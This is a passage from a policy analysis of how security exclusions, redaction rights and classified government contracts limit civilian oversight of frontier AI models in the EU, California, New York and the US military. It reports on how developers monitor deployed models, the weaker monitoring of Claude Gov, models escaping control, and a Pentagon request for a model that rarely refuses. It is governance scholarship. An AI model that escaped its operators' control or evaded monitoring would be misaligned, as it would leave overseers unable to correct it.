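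A search that finds no rule is weak evidence that none exists if many rules are unpublished. In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks a defence ministry is equally likely to have a rule on testing AI models or not. If ministries publish 19 out of 20 such rules, a search that finds nothing should lower the observer's estimate that a rule exists from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If they publish only half, the estimate should fall only to 33 per cent.

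Outsiders therefore cannot tell a ministry with strict secret rules from one with no rules. This helps careless ministries and is unfair to careful ones. Civilian overseers also do not know whether to rely on a ministry's internal checks or press for better ones.

In many of these countries a civilian overseer would have limited powers even without a security exclusion. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected were in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on a model developer to have its model evaluated. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the results with a named authority. An exclusion removes the most oversight where the civilian duties are strong, which is one reason to look closely at the places where frontier developers are based.

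### Redactions under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the enacted text, copied in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model they deploy. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

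A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer judges this itself, without needing a federal official to confirm that publication would do harm, and the information need not be classified. The right is therefore broader than the national-security clause in the EU's code of practice, under which a company may remove only what a law requires.

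SB 53 attaches two duties to redaction that the European clause lacks. The developer must describe the character and justification of a redaction in the published version, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, a company might write that it had removed two sentences about a customer on national-security grounds. If that would reveal too much, it could write something vaguer, or perhaps nothing.

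The second duty preserves evidence but gives no one an automatic right to see it. No official has to approve a redaction, and the developer does not have to send the original to the state. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could try to obtain the original in a lawsuit, but the federal government would probably resist if the document was classified.

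On its face, the redaction right covers only what a developer "publishes", so a company could not use it to remove passages from an incident report or from a summary of internal risks that it sends to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. To protect these submissions, legislators exempted them from California's public-records law and required the office to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. These precautions may suit trade secrets, but they do not authorise state employees to read classified information.

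The state could also miss incidents that developers report to the federal government instead. SB 53 allows the office to designate a federal reporting scheme as a substitute for its own if the federal standards are at least equivalent. A developer could then follow the federal scheme after declaring its intention to the office. The scheme would not have to send any reports to California, so the state might know that a company had switched to it but not what the company had reported.

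### Federal activity and federal contracts

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

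That omission affects much of the law, because the published frameworks, the risk assessments and the summaries for the state all concern catastrophic risk. If the US military used a model in a lawful cyber operation, the developer would not have to assess what the operation might destroy. The omission is reasonable, because a state government should not supervise federal military operations.

The exclusion is less clear when something goes wrong during lawful federal work. If a model escaped its operators' control on a military network, the developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful federal project and so fell outside the definition of "catastrophic risk". The better reading is probably that the risk came from the model's behaviour, which the agency had neither ordered nor wanted. Developers must still report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model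 if either leads to death or bodily injury, because those duties do not depend on the definition.

Under section 5(d) of SB 53, a developer's contract with a federal body overrides any part of the act with which it "strictly conflicts". For example, if a contract forbids a company to mention a model and SB 53 requires a public report on it, the contract prevails. This may be the act's broadest allowance for secrecy, because it applies to contracts with any federal body, for both classified and unclassified work.

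The word "strictly" presumably means that a company must still do whatever it can without breaking the contract. For example, it might have to publish a report that omits the customer's name. But the company helps to negotiate the contract, and SB 53 does not require either party to show it to the state. An agency and a developer that both wanted to conceal a model could therefore write in a clause that conflicts with SB 53. The law also bars developers from making contracts that stop safety staff from reporting violations to the attorney general or to federal authorities. A federal contract that strictly conflicted with this ban would override it as well.

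### Whether delivery to a classified network counts as deployment

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition has no exception for government customers or secure networks. A federal agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, so a developer that delivers a new model to an agency's classified network for operational use has deployed it.

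The report must include the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The developer could redact much of this for national security, but even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model existed. To keep the model's existence secret, the developer would need a conflicting federal contract or a federal law that forbade publication.

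Some deliveries do not trigger the duty. SB 53 does not count a model as deployed if a third party receives it for the primary purpose of development or evaluation. An agency could test a model for months on that basis, and the word "primary" seems to allow some operational use. A developer also does not need a new report when it installs an unmodified public model on a classified network.

It is harder to tell whether an adapted version requires a disclosure. The developer's framework describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require one, so a company could set a high threshold. If the agency adapted the model after delivery, the developer would not have deployed anything further. A company might also run the model itself and give the agency only the results. This could count as internal use, in which case the company would send a confidential summary of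 any catastrophic risk assessment to the state and not to the public.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that the act will require developers to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risks and report safety incidents. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

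Legislators rewrote the act to match California's, so its redaction right is probably similar. An important difference is who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the New York Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and enforce the act. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. The New York department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost ten years, might be able to specify how developers must justify redactions, for instance, but it could not authorise anyone to disclose classified information.

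Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a principle called preemption, but this had not changed either act by April 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that this effort could target both acts. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so displacing the acts would require a federal statute, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that they conflict with existing federal law.

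SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. This can already matter for classified information, because a company cannot lawfully publish it to satisfy a state's reporting rules. A new federal statute that displaced state AI laws altogether would have a much larger effect, because it would also remove the duties that now apply to unclassified models.

### The laws compared

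The table sets these clauses beside the EU rules. The entries for New York assume that its redaction right follows California's.

| Law and clause | Type of clause | Who invokes it | Whether the overseer learns of it | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Scope exclusion | The company or ministry | Not automatically | The Commission, national authorities and courts, afterwards |
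| EU code of practice, model reports | Redaction right | The company | Perhaps, from gaps in the report | The AI Office, which can ask for more |
| Council of Europe convention, national security | Optional exemption with a condition | The state | Article 3 requires no notice | Courts, if the activity breaches human-rights law |
| Council of Europe convention, defence | Scope exclusion | Nobody needs to; it applies automatically | Article 3 requires no notice | Nobody under the convention's own rules |
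| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Scope exclusion | The agency or its supplier | Not through the Act's ordinary duties | The science ministry, if it suspects a violation |
| SB 53, published documents | Redaction right | The developer | Usually, because the developer must describe the redaction where security allows | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| SB 53, lawful federal activity | Exception within a definition | The developer, when it assesses risks | Not automatically | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
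| SB 53, federal contracts | Exemption where a contract conflicts | The agency and the developer | Not automatically | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act, published documents | Probably a redaction right | The developer | Probably, as in California | The Department of Financial Services |

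## Classified contracts between governments and AI developers

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the EU's military exclusion depends on what a developer supplies to a ministry and for what purpose. The contracts therefore determine much of what a civilian overseer can learn. Lawsuits have made more of their contents public than any AI law has. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sued the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) for excluding it from military work, and the news site The Intercept sued to obtain the department's contracts with AI companies.

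### How a model reaches a classified network

The most detailed public account of a national-security deployment is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. Much of the account comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it.

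The process starts with a contract, which an agency may sign with the developer or with a larger contractor whose product contains the model. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do.

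The developer also needs permission to handle classified information. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. Its employees still need their own clearances. Running a model in a government cloud requires separate approval, and the approvals Claude received in June 2025 covered only unclassified material, some of it sensitive.

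The developer may then adapt the model. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behaviour, monitoring that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and the usage policy. Monitoring is weaker on Claude Gov, the government version, because it gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for military partners was also looser. By January 2026 it permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

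Agencies can have good reasons to want an adapted version of a model. People who study dangerous diseases or foreign weapons have to ask questions that a public chatbot should often decline to answer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to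 install it.

The developer receives very little information about how its system is used. Lin described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did.

| Information about Claude Gov | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | Knows | Know what Anthropic tells them |
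| Results of tests before installation | Receives feedback | Know |
| Prompts | Cannot see them | Can see them |
| Risk scores for prompts | Cannot see them | Hold them |

If a regulator asked Anthropic how the military was using Claude, the company might therefore truthfully answer that it did not know. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the US had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

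Other developers may see more of how their models are used. Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's systems vary in supplier, deployment method and security level. A developer that runs the model itself in a secure cloud could in principle monitor how customers use it, but one that hands over a copy cannot.

### The prototype agreements of July 2025

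In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The official announcements gave few details. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. It had obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

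Besides the sale of software, all four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies advise on those plans and brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings take place in classified settings.

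The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". A military customer may therefore hear about a model before any civilian overseer does. A defence ministry can reasonably want this, and the contracts do not require the companies to keep such information from regulators. But an employee who learns something in a classified briefing cannot repeat it to a regulator who lacks a clearance, even if it concerns the company's own product.

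Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that independent experts should do it instead. Her criticism is fair if the Pentagon relies mainly on the forecasts. They are less worrying if they supplement its own tests, since a developer usually knows things about an unfinished model that outsiders couldn't find out.

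Later versions of the agreements added "deliverables", the things that a contractor must hand over. The government redacted the descriptions of the new deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether they are new models, versions of old ones, pieces of software or training courses.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, is the only released document that reflects a deployment on classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. These engineers may work with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

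The section might describe how OpenAI monitors the military's use, how the Pentagon monitors the model, or both. The usual reasons for keeping monitoring methods secret would justify withholding technical details, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding who does the monitoring and to whom they report. The documents about Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about those companies, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

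### The disputed draft on refusals

In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in an expanded version of the contract numbered P00003. OpenAI appears to agree to P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

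OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was ever in force. According to OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans, the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before anyone signed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

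OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a version. It is unproven that OpenAI agreed, because the signed page could refer to a later text with the same number. The episode also shows that a civilian overseer would struggle to rely on contracts. If the government's own lawyer could not say at once which text was final, a regulator who demanded "the contract" might receive the wrong one without realising it.

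### The terms Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

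On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide its services without its restrictions on their use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he formalised on 3 March under two statutes.

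The Pentagon had a serious argument that commanders cannot plan around a tool whose supplier might object in the middle of an operation, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable in combat. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

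A separate incident bears more directly on who can check how AI is used. On 3 January US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its technology. Michael still listed Anthropic's question to Palantir among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

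Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could find out whether customers were following its policy. The Pentagon could reasonably worry about a supplier that asks about a secret operation, because the question itself might spread information. But few companies will ask such questions if they can lose contracts for doing so.

### OpenAI's agreement and its published limits

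OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The Pentagon soon had similar agreements with Google and xAI, and in May it reached eight agreements with technology companies.

OpenAI names three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement contains them. They overlap closely with the two limits that Anthropic had lost its contracts for defending. The Pentagon may have accepted them from OpenAI and not from Anthropic partly because of how they were worded. The contract language that OpenAI published on 28 February permits all lawful purposes and prohibits directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already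 requires human control. The Pentagon's own lawyers would presumably be the first to decide whether a use was lawful.

The company also said in that post that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and cleared employees involved, which would let it verify for itself that nobody had crossed its limits. If so, OpenAI can check far more than Anthropic could. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is weak evidence. The redacted section on system oversight might settle the question.

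Even a developer that can see everything cannot replace a civilian overseer. The employees who watch for violations work for a company that wants to keep the government as a customer, and secrecy rules would prevent them from reporting a classified violation to a state regulator or a journalist.

### Two courts on who controls a model

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the two statutes had separate routes of appeal. The courts ruled in opposite ways, partly because the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

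Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost every claim, calling the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". She held that the older statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, does not cover openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into installed models through a "backdoor". Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company, and Lin pointed out that many other suppliers could also hide something in an update.

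The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute. The majority disagreed with her about free speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

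Both courts accepted that Anthropic could not control a model after installation, but they differed over how far the Pentagon could protect itself by testing each new one. Lin relied on the fact that the Pentagon tests each new model and chooses when to install it. She noted that it had audited Anthropic's existing technology and did not claim to have found anything wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three D.C. Circuit judges had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough.

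The majority's worry raises a problem for all testing of AI models. The Pentagon holds the installed model, runs its own evaluations and can see every prompt. If it still cannot be confident that a new version lacks some unwanted behaviour, a civilian regulator with a few weeks of access to a public version has even less reason to be confident. Tests are still useful, but an inspector who also knows how the developer trained the model, and on what data, is more likely to find such behaviour than one who sees only the model's answers.

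The two rulings also affect what a developer can ask for in a contract. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint. The point is sound, though CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court. A company that wants to audit military use of its model now has a strong reason not to say so. However, OpenAI says it obtained limits and a means of checking them, which suggests that a company the Pentagon trusts can still negotiate.

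Congress learned little from the designation. Under the older statute, Hegseth had to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The court case revealed much more, because the government filed its entire record publicly. The government did not claim that classified evidence was an obstacle, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a dispute whose important documents were secret.

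### The move off Anthropic's models

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, including all work on Maven, the Palantir system that analyses intelligence data. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the same on CBS and added that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026).

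These statements agree with each other and are probably true, but they all come from the customer, its contractor or reporters who depend on them. Anthropic has no usage records with which to confirm them. Other parts of the government were less consistent. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, weeks after Hegseth named the company a security risk. A public ban is therefore not conclusive evidence of which models an agency uses.

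On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other designation both remain in effect.

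### Whether published safety documents cover government versions

Besides their safety frameworks, frontier developers publish system cards, which report the company's tests of a particular model. Some also publish a description of how they want their models to behave. These documents give overseers only a partial description of what the military uses.

Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025 with a short announcement rather than a system card. The company said that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others and that they refused less often when working with classified information. These statements are compatible, but they don't show how much less often the models refuse or whether the change has side effects in other areas. Lin's order, which exists only because of the lawsuit, contains more information about Claude Gov's safeguards than the announcement does.

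Anthropic wrote its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, for its general-access models. The company acknowledges that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, but does not list them. Claude Gov seems an obvious candidate, though the company could also mean models with quite harmless uses. A regulator who used the constitution to judge Claude Gov would therefore be relying on a document that may not apply to it.

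By contrast, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, include a few principles that apply to every deployment, among them that nobody should use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance. On paper, a military version would have to follow these principles. But the Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and only tests of a particular version could show how that version behaves.

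Safety frameworks are more likely to extend to government versions, since their rules usually depend on what a model can do rather than who buys it. However, the evidence that a company followed its framework usually appears in reports on particular models. If there is no report on the government version, outsiders have to assume that the public version's results also apply to it. That assumption is safer for a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, than for its refusals to share that knowledge, because adapting a model for an agency is likely to change refusals first.

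Vincent reported in September 2026 on "military-tuned" frontier models on the Pentagon's systems. The phrase is the outlet's own, and the article does not explain how these models differ from commercial ones. The developer might have trained them further, or it might only have changed their instructions or installed them on a secure network. The rest of the article suggests modest changes. It describes the Pentagon as using commercial frontier models, and Michael spoke of soldiers trying newer versions of ChatGPT. One official complained that he worked faster at home with a paid Claude subscription because GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email. His complaint was about restricted tools and gives no sign of a secret, superior model, but GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the complaint is weak evidence about what runs on classified platforms.

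### Evidence of hidden uses, versions and models

There is strong evidence that outsiders cannot see how the military uses known models. US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a March Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. It did so after Hegseth's ban, although his order allowed up to six months for the transition. The public learned of this use from journalists and, as far as outsiders can tell, so did Anthropic's regulators.

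There is also good evidence of government versions of AI models whose details are hidden. Claude Gov's name is public, but only fragments of information about its behaviour and safeguards are. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version that would rarely refuse requests, though the final contract may not provide for one. Some of these versions may count as undisclosed models, depending on what their developers have privately told each regulator.

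The contracts and court papers contain no evidence of a model that a developer trained from the start for an agency and concealed from everyone else. The redacted deliverables could include one, but they could just as well be reports or software. The Pentagon's stated strategy makes such a model less likely for ordinary military work. Michael said that the department had been wrong to depend on a single model, since the leading company changes every month, and that it now wanted several. A model built in secret for one customer would soon fall behind newer models unless the developer kept retraining it at great expense.

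None of this rules out a small project for a more specialised purpose, such as hacking or code-breaking. A freedom-of-information request would probably not reveal one, because the government would redact the contract or refuse to confirm that it existed. The lack of evidence for such a project should therefore lower an observer's suspicion only a little.

Officials can know about a model before the public does without anyone breaking a rule, as happened with Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made the model available outside the company, and announced it on 7 April 2026. Between the briefings and the announcement, whether Mythos counted as undisclosed depended on the overseer. An official who had attended a briefing could question the company about the model, while a state regulator who had not been told about it would not have known to ask.

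## Who may inspect military and intelligence AI in the United States

Federal overseers can inspect some AI work that a company may not describe to a state regulator. Some congressional committees read classified material, government auditors employ cleared staff, and federal judges may see classified material without holding a clearance. What these overseers learn about a model depends partly on what agencies must record about it, and the recording rules changed in June 2026.

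### What the 2024 memorandum required

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which required military, intelligence and other national-security agencies to appoint chief AI officers, protect whistleblowers and keep an annual inventory of their "high-impact" AI. The White House published both the memorandum (2024) and a companion document containing the detailed rules, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

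The framework prohibited some uses of AI outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained staff.

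An agency could use AI for high-impact purposes, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, but it had to assess the risks in writing and test the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped to develop the system also had to evaluate it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for a year at a time but had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish the total number of waivers each year.

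These records would have helped an inspector check how an agency used AI, but they would have been less useful for finding an undisclosed model. The inventory listed uses, not models, and went to the national security adviser instead of Congress or any civilian body. The framework also did not cover most research, or the evaluation of a commercial product that an agency was considering buying. An agency could therefore have studied a secret model for some time without having to list it.

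### What NSPM-11 put in its place

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with a new directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should normally adapt commercial or open-source technology, but may customise it or develop their own where security or the mission requires.
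- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads are responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

The adaptation pillar expressly permits models that have no public counterpart and directs agencies to share them with each other where possible. Sharing would mean more officials knew that a model existed, but all of them would work in national security.

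Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause follows from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and a commander would understandably want it. It also puts other suppliers in the position Anthropic was already in with Claude Gov, so a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in an installed model would have to persuade the agency using it to act. The clause does not prohibit monitoring, so a contract could still let the developer see how an agency uses the model.

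As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the four pillars will probably become contract terms. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. These exceptions let agencies keep using a company that the president's policy would exclude, whereas NSM-25's waivers released agencies from safeguards. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the number of exceptions.

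The memorandum left much of the detail to later documents, which agencies had to produce within 90 or 120 days. The most important for oversight are these:

| Document | Due in 2026 | What NSPM-11 provides about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Nothing |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Nothing |
| Annex on sensitive matters | 3 September | Classified |
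| Strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices | 3 October | Publication after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing national-security AI | 3 October | Publication after review, "where appropriate" |

None of the five appears to have become public by early December, though agencies may have finished them on time and kept them internal.

The Pentagon's weapons directive, 3000.09, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so its definitions determine which software gets that review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. If the Pentagon adopted the broader definition,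 a general-purpose model that helped to choose targets could need senior approval, even though people would not normally call it a weapon.

### Exempt systems and missing inventories

Civilian agencies follow different rules, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They must manage the risks of high-impact AI and publish a yearly list of their AI uses. These rules do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition of such a system as any information system that the federal government, or someone acting for it, operates for intelligence, national-security codes or the command of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon.

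Whether a system counts as a national security system depends on what it does and for whom. A model that a contractor runs for an intelligence service is part of such a system, but the same model on the developer's own research computers normally is not, because the developer is not operating it for the government. The exemption therefore frees the agency from the civilian guidance but does not release the developer from duties under other laws, such as California's SB 53.

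The Pentagon has a wider exemption from the public lists. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, it explained that it had inventories from only 11 because the Defense Department did not have to submit one. The public lists therefore leave out even the Pentagon's ordinary office tools. For a later GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. This is more than the public can learn from the lists, though a "use" could be anything from a chatbot for the whole workforce to a tool that a single unit is trying out.

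National security systems still have their own rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for them that match or exceed the civilian ones. Under NSPM-11, the new governance policy for AI need only be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which represents several agencies, are jointly responsible for writing that policy. These agencies know the systems well, but they have little reason to write rules that let outsiders inspect them.

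### The dispute over accountability

The administration bases its case on the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that accountability runs from the American people through their elected president to the soldier, and that commanders and agency heads answer for the use of AI at every level. It also describes NSM-25 as a burden that slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

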